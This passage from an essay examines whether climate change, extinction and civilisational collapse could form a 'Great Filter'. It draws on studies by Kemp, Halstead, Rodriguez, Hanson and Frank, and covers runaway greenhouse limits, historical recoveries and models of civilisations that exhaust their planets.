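where C is the concentration in parts per million, 280 is its pre-industrial value, and S is the climate sensitivity, the warming from one doubling. The usual best estimate of S is 3 °C. At today's 426 parts per million the formula gives about 1.8 °C, once the oceans have caught up. But S is uncertain. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, cite an 18% chance that it exceeds 4.5 °C, in which case the same air would eventually bring 2.7 °C.

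Most projections of warming by the end of this century fall between 2 and 4 °C. Kemp and colleagues quote a range of 2.1 to 3.9 °C on the path the world was following, or about 2.1 °C if governments kept every pledge. In 2025, the UN Environment Programme estimated 2.8 °C under current policies. John Halstead, who researched climate change for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, estimated 2.7 °C in 2022, with about a 5% chance of 4 °C. He thought the chance of 6 °C had fallen from over 10% to well below 1%, because clean energy had become cheaper and climate policy stronger.

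Those projections assume that nature keeps absorbing carbon. Over the past 150 years, land and oceans have taken up more than half of the greenhouse gases people emitted, but PIK reports that some forests and soils are absorbing less or have begun to release carbon. In its 2026 edition, PIK asks whether climate models overestimate how much carbon the land will keep absorbing. If they do, the same emissions will cause more warming than projected.

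### The rate of extinction and the total lost

The extinction rate is the number of extinctions per million species-years, where a species-year is one species existing for one year. If 100 out of a million species die out in a year, the rate is 100. PIK's limit of 10 is about ten times a common estimate of the natural rate, and PIK estimates today's rate at 100 to 1,000.

The five great mass extinctions of the past 500 million years each destroyed more than 75% of species. If today's extinction rate r stays constant, the share of species lost after t years is 1 − exp(−rt). At 100 extinctions per million species per year (r = 0.0001), 75% of species would be gone after about 14,000 years. At 1,000, it would take about 1,400 years.

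Biologists have recorded roughly 900 extinctions since 1500, about half a percent of the species they have assessed. The true share is probably higher, because many species vanish before anyone describes them. More than 47,000 species, 28% of those assessed, are at risk of extinction. Anthony Barnosky and colleagues calculated in 2011 that if all threatened species died out within a century and losses then continued at that pace, mammals, birds and amphibians would lose 75% of their species in about 240 to 540 years.

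A mass extinction that killed 75% of species over 50,000 years would have had an average rate of only 28 extinctions per million species-years, so today's rate looks worse than that of a mass extinction. The comparison is a little unfair, because fossils usually give averages over very long periods, which hide short bursts. Even so, species are disappearing at a rate typical of a mass extinction. Most of the species that a sixth mass extinction would kill are still alive and could recover if people protected them.

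It is less clear how much species loss threatens human survival. People depend on other species for pollination, fertile soil, fish and clean water, so a large loss of species would hurt them badly. But a few crops supply most of the world's calories, and farmers grow them in fields that have already lost nearly all their wild species. In 2018, the ecologists Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza found growing scepticism that biodiversity loss threatened humanity's existence. They thought civilisation would survive, barring something as unlikely as the loss of 90% of biodiversity.

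### What a climate collapse would look like

Researchers often use "collapse" without saying what would be left. Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo (2022), in *Climate change and the threat to civilization*, define it as losing the capacity to govern, above all to maintain security, the rule of law, and supplies of food and water. They describe three degrees of collapse. In a local collapse, vulnerable places fail while the rest of the world adapts. In the "broken world", a term borrowed from the philosopher Tim Mulgan, cities and whole countries fail across the globe, and the surviving governments struggle with lasting shortages. In a global collapse, people abandon virtually all large cities, no working states remain, and the population falls sharply.

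Only a global collapse could come close to being a late filter, and even then survivors might rebuild. Steel and colleagues expect collapse to spread from local failures over a century or more. They admit that this is speculative, because historians have studied only local collapses.

Direct damage to farming or water supplies could cause a collapse, and so could people's reactions to that damage, such as export bans or wars over food. Climate change could also weaken societies until another shock, such as a pandemic, made them collapse. Past societies seldom collapsed from climate alone, so these combined causes are more plausible than physical damage alone.

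### Food, heat, ecosystems and war

Food is the most obvious weak point because a few regions grow much of it. Kemp and colleagues cite a study that estimated the chance of maize harvests falling by more than 10% in all four of the biggest producing regions in the same year. At 2 °C of warming the chance is 7% a year, which makes such a failure more likely than not within ten years. At 4 °C it is 86% a year. The study assumed that breeders do not develop more heat-tolerant maize. Even with that assumption, the losses are closer to those in the smallest simulated nuclear war than to those in the largest, and they would arrive slowly enough for farmers to move or change crops.

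Heat kills when the air is too hot and humid for sweat to evaporate and cool the body. According to The Daily Climate's *Earth's worsening climate crisis demands immediate action*, climate change already causes about 370,000 heat deaths a year, or roughly 0.6% of all deaths. The number could rise steeply. About 30 million people now live in places with an average yearly temperature above 29 °C, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. Kemp and colleagues estimate that, with fairly high emissions and rapid population growth, around two billion would live in such places by 2070. Many of these places are in poor countries with unstable governments, which are least able to pay for cooling or move people in an orderly way.

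Ecosystems and ice sheets can also reach tipping points. Drought and fire might turn much of the Amazon rainforest into drier, more open land. The Atlantic currents that warm northern Europe might stop, which would also weaken the monsoons that water crops in India and West Africa. In climate models, the chance of the currents stopping is 1% to 5% with 4 °C of warming, though Halstead thought the models probably understate it. One tipping point can also bring others closer, for example when a dying forest releases carbon that warms the Arctic. Kemp and colleagues call this a tipping cascade.

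The speed of these changes matters as much as their size. Kemp and colleagues report that about 2 °C of warming could make the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet irreversible, and that 6 to 9 °C could eventually cause East Antarctica to lose enough ice to raise sea level by more than 40 metres. That rise would flood most of the world's major ports, but it would take many centuries. Corals have much less time, since heat severe enough to cause bleaching affected about 84% of the world's reef area between January 2023 and September 2025.

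In January 2026 the British government published a national security assessment of ecosystem collapse. Its analysts judged that critical ecosystems, including tropical rainforests, northern forests and coral reefs, were on a path to collapse, and that some might begin to fail from about 2030. They focused on failed harvests, rising food prices, migration and conflict over resources, which are serious dangers for a country that imports much of its food. They did not assess whether humanity would survive.

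Drought can contribute to war and migration, though it is hard to say how much. Steel and colleagues cite Syria as a possible example of local collapse. Models suggest that climate change made the drought before its civil war more than twice as likely, but political conflict and incompetent government also mattered. Steel and colleagues add that the arrival of Syrian refugees strengthened right-wing populism in Europe, so one country's collapse can unsettle others. According to Halstead, researchers broadly agree that climate has so far been a much weaker cause of civil war than poverty and weak government, but they sharply disagree about whether that will last.

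War between nuclear powers is the most dangerous possibility on this list. Halstead found it hard to see climate change driving a war between the United States and Russia or China, but thought it could plausibly add to tension between India and Pakistan, which both depend on rivers from the Himalayas. India suspended their water-sharing treaty in April 2025 after a militant attack, not because of a drought. If a water shortage helped start a nuclear war there, the famine estimates for nuclear winter would apply. Climate change alone could not kill billions of people as quickly.

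### Could warming kill everyone?

Kemp and colleagues think researchers have neglected the worst cases. They call warming of 3 °C or more by 2100 extreme, and cite a search of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, which found that such warming receives less attention than its likelihood deserves. This is partly because the Paris targets steered research towards 1.5 and 2 °C, and partly because scientific culture favours caution. They also stress that a society can fail in many places at once, as banks did in 2008, even when no single shock is overwhelming. They don't estimate how likely extinction is, and say that the probabilities are unknown.

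Halstead concluded more firmly that extinction from the direct effects of climate change is extremely unlikely, and he could not get the probability above 1 in 100,000. He argued partly that some studies assumed five or even ten trillion tonnes of carbon remained in the ground, while estimates of how much people could extract range from one to three trillion. Burning all of that extractable carbon would most likely warm the planet by 7 °C, with a one in six chance of more than 9.5 °C. Life has survived several periods when Earth was as much as 17 °C warmer than now.

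The geological argument is weaker than it sounds, because animals and plants in those hot periods had usually had a long time to adapt, and people are now warming the planet much faster. Kemp and colleagues point out that climate change played a part in all five mass extinctions, and that carbon is now entering the air at a speed without geological precedent. Halstead replies that warm or rapidly warming periods since the start of the Cretaceous, 145 million years ago, have not brought ecological disaster, and he thinks the earlier disasters may have depended on conditions that no longer exist. Whichever view is right, a global food system is much more fragile than life as a whole.

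Geography is a better reason to expect survivors. Much of Canada and Siberia has an average temperature below freezing, and would stay far below 29 °C even after 20 °C of warming. Poor soils would limit farming there, so these regions might feed only a fraction of today's population, but humans would go extinct only if nobody could live there or anywhere else.

The two sides differ more over indirect effects. Halstead relies partly on economic models in which 4 °C of warming reduces world income by about 5%, or 25% in the more pessimistic ones, while income per person rises several times over. If income tripled and climate change then reduced it by a quarter, people would still be more than twice as rich as now. But these models generally assume that economies keep growing, and they mostly leave out the tipping points, wars and financial crises that Kemp and colleagues fear. Steel and colleagues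 add that cheap renewable energy and official pledges do not guarantee low emissions, since coal use reached a record high in 2021.

Halstead wrote his report for longtermists, who give great weight to how present choices affect the distant future, but even some of them think climate change deserves more attention. *Longtermists should take climate change very seriously*, a blog post replying to the report, notes that some longtermists regard even a small risk of extinction as worse than the near certainty of major climate change. Climate change could matter enormously without being part of the Great Filter.

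### The runaway greenhouse

A runaway greenhouse would leave no survivors. Normally a warmer surface sends more heat to space, which brings the planet back into balance. But warmer air also holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and once the atmosphere contains enough of it, the heat escaping to space stops rising with temperature. If the planet absorbs more sunlight than this limit, it would keep heating and its oceans would boil away. *The runaway greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012) explains that the warming would stop only at about 1,400 kelvin (1,100 °C), when the surface glows at wavelengths that water vapour lets through.

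Goldblatt and Watson concluded that adding carbon dioxide to the air almost certainly could not cause a runaway greenhouse, even in principle. They were less sure about a jump to a much warmer but stable climate, because scientists understand hot, steamy atmospheres poorly.

A year later, Goldblatt and other colleagues calculated that water vapour absorbs more radiation than scientists had realised. They wrote that a runaway "may be much easier to initiate than previously thought", as National Geographic (2013) reported. They put the ceiling at about 282 watts per square metre. Earth absorbs only about 240, largely because clouds and ice reflect sunlight. The calculation left out clouds, which could make a runaway harder to start by reflecting sunlight or easier to start by trapping heat. The group still thought that human emissions were probably too small to start one.

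The climate scientist Raymond Pierrehumbert cited the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum as evidence against a runaway greenhouse effect. During this burst of warming about 56 million years ago, a large release of carbon made an already hot planet hotter, but no runaway followed. The Sun is about half a percent brighter now, which weakens the comparison only slightly.

The supply of fossil fuel also limits how far carbon dioxide can rise. Halstead cites models in which a runaway greenhouse effect needs more than 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Adding about 2.13 billion tonnes of carbon to the air raises the concentration by one part per million, so burning three trillion tonnes would bring it to only about 1,800, even if all the carbon stayed in the air.

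A smaller jump in temperature is harder to rule out. In one set of simulations, the low clouds that shade much of the subtropical ocean break up at around 1,200 parts per million, which adds about 8 °C to the warming already under way. Reaching that level from today's would require adding about 1.65 trillion tonnes of carbon to the air. If half of emissions stay in the air, people would have to emit 3.3 trillion tonnes, which is about three centuries' worth at the current rate and slightly more than the highest estimate of recoverable fuel. If forests and oceans absorbed less, the recoverable fuel could be enough to reach the threshold. Halstead thought it plausible that hundreds of millions of people would die in such a climate, but nobody has studied it closely.

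Skeptical Science's guide *Don't panic* points out that 1.5 °C of warming is already doing harm, with no sign of a runaway greenhouse effect. A runaway matters to the Great Filter because it is the only form of climate damage certain to end a civilisation permanently. If it needs more fuel than a planet like Earth contains, it can't be what stops nearly all civilisations.

### A danger without a single moment of failure

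A few people could start a nuclear war within minutes. Biosphere damage results from billions of people's decisions over generations, so no single decision can prevent it or make it certain. It also has no equivalent of the list of close calls from which Alfano estimated a yearly hazard of nuclear war. A society can deteriorate for a century with no clear year in which it failed.

Slow damage gives people time to respond, and they sometimes do. The ozone layer is the best example. CFCs were destroying it until the Montreal Protocol phased them out, and it is slowly recovering, though Sangomla reports that the recovery has slowed. This success also involved luck. The chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out in his 1995 Nobel lecture that industry could have developed similar compounds from bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. The world might then have had a severe ozone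 hole everywhere, in every season, by the 1970s, without any warning. Another civilisation could choose the bromine compounds before it had instruments to detect the damage.

The delay between burning fuel and the resulting damage is also the main reason the danger is hard to control. People who burn fuel benefit at once, while much of the damage falls on their descendants or on other countries. A government that waits for unmistakable harm before acting may find that the harm will continue for centuries. Those who control nuclear weapons, by contrast, have a strong reason to fear the immediate consequences of using them.

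Some kinds of damage last much longer than others. Airborne particles wash out within weeks of the pollution stopping, and the ozone layer recovers over decades. Forests can regrow in a few centuries if seeds and soil remain. Carbon dioxide stays above its natural level for hundreds of thousands of years unless people remove it, and an extinct species does not come back. After the worst mass extinctions, the variety of life took around ten million years to recover.

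Those periods are long compared with human history but short compared with the roughly 300 million years Earth has left for complex life. A 300,000-year return to normal carbon dioxide levels would take up a thousandth of that time, and ten million years would take up about a thirtieth. If some people survive, biosphere damage is more likely to delay a civilisation than to end its chances.

Environmental damage that people could otherwise live with might matter a great deal after a nuclear war. Kemp and colleagues call this a latent risk, which lies dormant until conditions change. Farmers with fertiliser, irrigation and weather forecasts can cope with a climate that people who had lost all three could not. The soot would fall out of the atmosphere within about a decade, and survivors would then face the warming caused by carbon dioxide emitted before the war.

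## Historical evidence on recovery from collapse

Nuclear war and biosphere damage would both probably leave survivors, so either could be a filter only if the survivors' descendants failed to rebuild an industrial society. Industrial society has never collapsed worldwide, so the nearest evidence on recovery comes from older and smaller disasters. In most of them, people survived and complex societies eventually returned, often with help from neighbours who had escaped.

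### Five disasters and their survivors

Scholars usually use "collapse" to mean something milder than total ruin. Sabin Roman's *Theories and Models* cites the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of social and political complexity. A kingdom can collapse in this sense while most of its people continue farming.

Between about 1200 and 1150 BC, the palace states of Mycenaean Greece and the Hittite empire in Anatolia fell, while Egypt and Assyria survived in weaker form. In *The Late Bronze Age Collapse, A Very Brief Introduction* (A Collection of Unmitigated Pedantry, 2026), the historian Bret Devereaux judges this collapse more severe than the fall of the western Roman Empire, though less total than scholars once supposed. The Greeks lost writing and regained it some four centuries later by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading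 people whose cities had survived.

The western Roman Empire broke up in the fifth century, but its eastern half lasted almost another thousand years. The city of Rome did not regain its peak population of a million until the 1930s, according to a summary of MacAskill's chapter on collapse by the video channel A Happier World. Rome's population makes the recovery look slower than it was, because trade and government had moved elsewhere. By the later Middle Ages, western Europeans had mechanical clocks, spectacles and cannon, which the Romans lacked.

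Most of the great Maya cities in the southern lowlands of Central America lost their kings, and then most of their people, around the ninth century. The end of royal rule did not empty all the cities at once. *People Continued to Live in Maya City After Its Collapse* (Saraceni 2026) reports that archaeologists have found traces of 96 small structures in one city. Cities farther north flourished later, scribes were still writing books when the Spanish arrived, and millions of people speak Mayan languages today.

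Genetic evidence does not support the severe population crash that made Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, the standard warning about ecological ruin. In the usual account, some 15,000 islanders cut down their forest, ran out of food and descended into war and cannibalism during the 1600s, leaving only 1,500 to 3,000 people by the time Europeans visited in the 1700s. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, tested this account with the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains were in French museum collections. People descended from few ancestors share longer stretches of DNA, so a crash would be detectable in their genomes. The team simulated histories in which the population fell to a tenth, fell by half or did not fall, and compared the results with the real genomes. The genomes fit a small founding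 group followed by steady growth, rather than a severe crash in the 1600s.

*Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience on Rapa Nui (Easter Island)* found steady population growth until Europeans arrived, though it had too few dates to tell whether the loss of the forest had any effect. The population crashed in the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders and smallpox then reduced their number to about 110. The islanders had destroyed their forest, and without timber for large canoes they gave up long voyages, but they kept feeding themselves. They had no neighbour within 1,900 kilometres to help them, so their situation was closer to that of a whole planet than the Greeks' or Romans' was.

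The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century, and perhaps a tenth of all people. Europe's population took about two centuries to recover, but its states, trades and universities carried on, so heavy loss of life alone need not cause a collapse. However, the plague left fields, tools and buildings intact, and a nuclear war would not. Hiroshima recovered quickly from a nuclear explosion, with a bank open within days and the population back to its earlier size within a decade, but it had help from the rest of Japan.

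No collapse in history has killed more than a fifth of the world's population, so there is no direct evidence about recovery from a disaster that kills nine people in ten everywhere at once.

### Would a modern collapse be worse?

Luke Kemp, who led the work on *Climate Endgame*, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (Penguin Random House, 2025) that the next collapse is likely to be longer and more dire than any before it. Kemp calls large societies built on hierarchies "Goliaths" and finds that growing inequality consistently precedes their fall. The fall was a relief for many subjects, who escaped taxes and went back to farming. In the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, Kemp says that people in the former Western Roman Empire grew taller and healthier.

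Kemp doubts that people today would fare as well, since all societies now belong to a single global economy. Rulers tend to fight to keep power as a state fails, and some now have nuclear weapons. Most people also depend on distant farms, factories and power stations, whereas a Roman peasant could keep farming without an emperor. The shocks are also bigger. Past societies often had to cope with a regional temperature change of about 1 °C, and the world may now face around 3 °C.

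The argument about dependence is strong for cities but weaker for the one to two billion people who still live by small-scale farming. Peace Magazine's review of *Goliath's Curse* considers the book's discussion of the future its weakest part, arguing that past collapses are no guide to the future. Kemp's reasons also concern how many people would die and how far survivors would fall, and none shows that survivors could never rebuild.

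### How few people could repopulate the Earth

The minimum viable population is the smallest group with enough genetic variety to sustain itself. Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020) puts it at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. A group of 1,000 would be about one in eight million of the people alive now.

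A group that falls below the minimum may survive, but inherited diseases become more common. About ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several genetic disorders, yet their numbers grew rapidly. Nineteenth-century hunters left perhaps a few dozen northern elephant seals, and there are now around 200,000. *Genomic and fitness consequences of a near-extinction event* reconstructed that crash from the DNA of 96 seals. Conservation biologists still often set population targets in the thousands, because a species also needs enough genetic variety to adapt to new conditions over the long run.

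Human ancestors may have spent a long time close to the minimum viable population. *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (2023) concluded from the genomes of 3,154 living people that only about 1,280 breeding individuals lived at any time between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. Cousins and Durvasula (2025) replied in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans* that a model without the bottleneck fits the data better. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* instead proposes that modern humans descend from two populations that separated and later mixed, one of which shrank sharply after the split.

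These bottlenecks would be weak evidence of resilience even if geneticists agreed about them, because we can find only the ones our ancestors survived. The Neanderthals, who also lived in small, scattered groups, died out.

### Rodriguez's case against extinction

The minimum number of people needed to repopulate the Earth matters only if a disaster might leave about that few survivors. Rodriguez considered three disasters of increasing severity and judged whether each would drive humanity extinct within about a generation.

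| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, with biological weapons as well | Fairly unlikely |

Even the middle case is harsher than the largest simulated nuclear war, after which about 1.4 billion people would still have food in the second year. Rodriguez expects that survivors could live on leftover supplies for a year to a decade while learning to farm and fish. With only 800,000 people left, the supplies would spoil long before the survivors could finish them.

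She takes seriously the evidence that untrained people die in unfamiliar places. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition, though fit and well supplied, died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for generations. But many survivors of a modern disaster would already be farmers in places they knew.

Most of her confidence comes from the number of separate groups. If n groups each have a chance f of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

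P(extinction) = fⁿ.

If the 800,000 survivors form 80 groups of 10,000 and each group has a 90% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 5,000. If each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is 45%, but Rodriguez finds it hard to believe that groups that large would nearly always fail. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000.

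The calculation is very sensitive to the assumption of independence. Let q be the chance that some shared cause kills every group, such as a lasting change in the climate or a disease that reaches them all. Then

P(extinction) = q + (1 − q)fⁿ.

If q is 5%, extinction is at least 5% likely no matter how many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges that groups would share some dangers, especially if only one region, such as part of Australia, stayed habitable. She also reports spending an hour or less on several steps of the argument. Few others have examined it more closely, since no university has a department for the subject (80,000 Hours, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*). But her conclusion can be far too optimistic and still count against a late filter, because if even half of all such disasters caused extinction, the other half would leave survivors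 who could try again.

### How long rebuilding might take

Survivors might farm or forage without ever rebuilding industry. In 2022, Rodriguez posted a companion draft examining this possibility, with a warning that parts of it were probably substantially wrong.

Farming seems easy to reinvent, because people in several regions took it up independently soon after the last ice age. Industrialization began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. That could mean it needed rare luck, or only that it spread too fast to begin independently elsewhere. China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines, but its growth later stalled. Historians disagree about whether that society was close to an industrial revolution or lacked something essential.

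Rodriguez assumed that an agricultural society would take 10,000 years on average to industrialise, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky to industrialise when it did. Books, tools, ruins and inherited institutions might speed this up by a factor of 3 to 90. Recovery would then take 100 to 3,700 years in the main case and 1,000 to 33,000 in the pessimistic one. Much of the speed-up comes from her guess that surviving institutions and values would make recovery five to ten times faster, which she calls very speculative. Without it, the slowest estimate rises to about 165,000 years.

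During that time a natural disaster, such as a supervolcanic eruption, might kill everyone. If extinction has a constant hazard h per year, and rebuilding takes R years on average and also happens at a constant rate, the chance of rebuilding first is

P(rebuild) = 1/(1 + hR).

The survival of the genus *Homo* suggests that the annual extinction hazard, h, is below 1 in 870,000. At that hazard, humanity has a 97% chance of rebuilding if the mean recovery time, R, is 30,000 years, and an 84% chance if it is 165,000 years. The record of *Homo sapiens* alone allows a hazard as high as 1 in 14,000, which lowers the chance at 30,000 years to 32%, still far too high for a filter.

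The philosopher Toby Ord reached a similar view in *The Precipice* (2020). He noted that isolated peoples have founded civilisations at least seven times, and that survivors would start with domesticated plants and animals that the first founders lacked. He thought a collapse might still be unrecoverable if extreme climate change or an engineered plague permanently reduced humanity to scattered foragers. He also worried that a collapse would leave people more exposed to the next disaster.

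Haydn Belfield, summarizing his chapter on recovery in Routledge's *How Worlds Collapse*, writes that a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or be unrecoverable, though neither can be ruled out. He thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's. Such a world would count as part of the filter only if its rulers stopped it from ever spreading into space.

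### Spent fuel and ores

Fred Hoyle doubted that civilisation could be rebuilt after a collapse, because the first one would have used up the coal, the oil and the best ores. The total amount of carbon left in the ground is weak evidence against his view. *What future for the Anthropocene?* (2015) explains that a fuel is useful only if it returns more energy than people spend extracting it. Only a small fraction of the carbon in the Earth's crust meets this condition, and an even smaller fraction returns enough energy to build an industrial society.

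Rodriguez points to coal that lies near the surface. In 2018 a single open mine in Wyoming, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons, twice Britain's output in 1850. But miners there use enormous machines, and people with picks and carts would dig far less. MacAskill worries that this easily reached coal is disappearing, which is another reason to leave it in the ground.

Charcoal could replace some of the coal, but producing it would take a lot of land. If a hectare of managed woodland yields about a tonne of charcoal a year, matching the 50 million tonnes of coal that Britain dug in 1850 would take 50 million hectares, more than twice the area of Great Britain. A small population spread over a continent could find that much forest, unlike a crowded country. Water and wind would provide power without fuel, and even a simple generator can turn a windmill's motion into electricity.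 Rebuilding without coal therefore looks possible, but slower and perhaps confined to fewer places.

Metals are a smaller problem, because people do not use them up. Ord says it is easier to reforge iron from old railings than to smelt it from ore, though steel will rust away if recovery takes thousands of years. Most of the easily reached sulphur is gone, but chemists can make sulphuric acid from pyrite, a common mineral. *A quick review of resource depletion* cites an estimate by Halstead that reserves of phosphorus, which farmers need for fertiliser, would last at least 6,000 years.

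Fossil fuel depletion is a greater obstacle to recovery after biosphere damage than after a nuclear war. A war this century would leave most of the remaining coal in the ground. A civilisation that had overheated its planet by burning fossil fuels for centuries would leave its successors less coal and a hotter climate.

### Damaged climates and surviving weapons

Soot from a nuclear war would clear within about a decade, but warming from carbon dioxide would last for hundreds of thousands of years. By 2022, Rodriguez thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely than she had in her draft, and she gave this lasting warming as the biggest reason. Farming began only after the climate became mild and stable, and a much hotter, less predictable climate might prevent people from producing the surplus that supports towns and specialists.

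Canada and Siberia would probably stay cool enough to live in, so the objection depends on whether they could support a large society. Nobody has worked this out for people without fertiliser, modern crop varieties or forecasts. This may be the most serious objection to recovery, because the warming could affect every region for longer than humans have existed as a species.

Surviving weapons matter mainly after a nuclear war. Rodriguez doubts that groups unable to restore a power grid could launch a global attack or find every scattered band of survivors. The danger is greater if everyone has crowded into one region, where fallout from a fight between neighbours could reach them all. Warheads also need maintenance. Many contain tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion and decays by half about every 12 years. Enriched uranium keeps for millions of years, so a rebuilt society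 might be able to skip enrichment, the hardest part of making a bomb.

### Lost knowledge and repeated collapses

People can forget a technique even while its products survive. Europeans mostly forgot how to make Roman concrete until 1824, although they could study the Pantheon. Islanders in the Torres group of Vanuatu forgot how to build seagoing canoes and were stranded for generations. Small populations are especially prone to this because most pupils do worse than their teacher, and a small population has few exceptional pupils to make up the loss.

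Modern survivors would have far more to learn from. Rodriguez counts about 80,000 libraries in very dry countries that a nuclear war would probably spare, where books could last for centuries. After seeing the first atomic test, James Conant, the president of Harvard, asked the university's librarian to plan for microfilming the most important works and burying copies around the country. The librarian sketched a plan for 500,000 volumes, but they dropped it, partly because they feared causing panic.

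Seed vaults and manuals would also help survivors recover. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, which simulates repeated collapse and recovery, treats such stores as a way to raise the share of a civilisation that survives. The vault at Svalbard in the Norwegian Arctic holds more than a million seed samples. But later generations could use a store only if they knew it existed, could reach it and understood its contents. Loss of knowledge is a greater danger after a nuclear war than during a slow ecological decline, because a war could kill specialists and burn city libraries within days, before people had time to teach others or copy records.

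Recovery does not guarantee safety, because the rebuilt society could destroy itself too. Suppose that a civilisation has a chance s of getting through its dangerous period, and after each failure a chance r of rebuilding. If these chances never change, it eventually succeeds with probability

s/(1 − r(1 − s)).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (s) and each collapse has a 90% chance of being followed by recovery (r), the chance of eventual success is about 9%, nine times that of a single attempt. If r is 50%, it is only 2%. These chances would probably change from one attempt to the next. Rodriguez thinks natural resources might support one or a few recoveries, but doubts they would support many. Later societies might also learn from the ruins of earlier ones. Repeated collapse can turn a recoverable disaster into a filter, but only if each new attempt is nearly as dangerous as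 the last and the means of rebuilding run out.

### A million years to try again

Hanson came to think that even a disaster that killed every human would probably not be final. In the Overcoming Bias post *Two Types of Future Filters*, he reasoned that a million years is plenty of time for humanity to begin spreading through space, and that a natural disaster is very unlikely to kill all life on Earth in the next few million years. Wars and other human-made disasters are more likely, but most would leave some animals and plants alive.

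In that post, Hanson used an estimate that Earth will stay habitable for about another 1.5 billion years. In his model, the gaps between hard evolutionary steps tend to be about as long as the time left after the last one, so he doubted that any had occurred in the last half billion years, since animals became common in the fossil record. If that is right, a disaster that destroyed nearly all animals would still leave life past its last hard step. Evolution would have time to produce large brains and technology again, so the disaster would be a long delay rather than a filter.

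The argument holds even if Earth stays fit for complex life for only 300 million years, as his earlier model implied. That is still more than four times as long as evolution took to get from the small mammals that outlived the dinosaurs to humans. The argument's weaker assumption is that intelligence evolves easily once animals exist. Hanson himself had listed tool-using animals with big brains as a possible hard step, and only one lineage in half a billion years has built an industrial society. If that took great luck, Earth would probably never produce another industrial society after human extinction, whatever else survived.

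Hanson classed nuclear war and ecological ruin as failures of too little coordination, which a world government might prevent. But he was about as worried by too much coordination. A government ruling one star system might ban interstellar settlement for fear of losing control of the colonists, and keep the ban for as long as civilisation lasted. Hanson thought this unlikely, but no more obviously unlikely than the death of all life on Earth. He did not know whether more world government would raise or lower the chance of a future filter.

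## Simulations of civilisations that exhaust or destroy themselves

We cannot measure how often industrial civilisations survive, because we know of only one and its history is unfinished. Some researchers simulate them instead. They write rules for how a population grows, what it uses up and what can go wrong, and a computer works out hundreds or thousands of histories. The results are often given as survival times. These follow entirely from the rules, though they are easy to mistake for measurements, so it matters which rule produced them.

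### Die-off, steady state and collapse

The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the present period, in which people have become one of the main forces changing the planet. In *The Anthropocene Generalized*, Frank, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2018) explored whether other civilisations would go through something similar. Their models link an equation for population size to one for the state of the planet, such as its average temperature. Using resources makes the population grow faster, but it also damages the environment, which then supports fewer people. The simplest model has one resource. A second model adds another resource that does a different amount of damage, and a third also lets damage cause further damage once it passes a certain point.

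The models produced three kinds of history. In a steady state, the population and the temperature level off without disaster. In a die-off, the population overshoots what the planet can support, falls, and settles at a lower level. In a collapse, it drops towards zero. The astrophysicist Adam Frank, who led the work, said in Scientific American's *Alien Anthropocene* that some die-offs killed nine-tenths of the population, and that a complex society might not survive such a loss. The University of Rochester's *Alien apocalypse* describes the history that Frank found most frightening. The civilisation notices the damage, switches to a cleaner energy source and seems to recover, but collapses because it acted too late.

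Frank has said that the three outcomes turn up about equally often in the model. Those shares depend on which combinations of growth, foresight and planetary fragility the modellers tried, and nobody knows which combinations are common on real planets, so the shares don't imply that one civilisation in three collapses. Frank says the team wanted to compare successful histories with unsuccessful ones, not to predict any particular planet's fate. In the models, an early switch to clean energy helps, and a fragile planet leaves less time for it.

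The team based the models partly on Easter Island, where, according to the University of Rochester, a population of some 10,000 exhausted its resources and fell to about 2,000 by the eighteenth century. Genomes from the island that geneticists published in 2024 show no such crash. This finding doesn't affect the mathematics of the models, but it removes one of the few cases in which a human population seemed to behave as they describe.

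### Burning fuel on other planets

Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"*, replaced the abstract "state of the planet" with a simple climate model. Their civilisations get all their energy by burning fuel, so carbon dioxide builds up in proportion to the population:

dP/dt = CN,

where N is the population, P is the concentration of carbon dioxide and C is the amount each person adds per year. While the planet is uncrowded, the population changes at the rate

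dN/dt = R₀N × [1 + (P − P₀)/ΔP − ((T − T₀)/ΔT)²].

R₀ is the growth rate before industry, and P₀ and T₀ are the carbon dioxide level and temperature at that time. The second term in the brackets represents the benefits of technology, which double the growth rate once carbon dioxide has risen by ΔP. The third term represents the harm from warming, which cancels the original growth rate when the temperature has risen by ΔT. A separate rule slows growth as the population approaches the maximum the planet can support, assumed to be 20 billion.

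Savitch and colleagues started their Earth model in 1820 and set ΔP to 30 parts per million and ΔT to 5 °C. They based the birth rate on an assumed gap of about 25 years between births, then adjusted the death rate and the emissions per person until the model matched two centuries of population and temperature records. The match is good, but the records include no population decline caused by warming, so they cannot test the part of the model that produces one.

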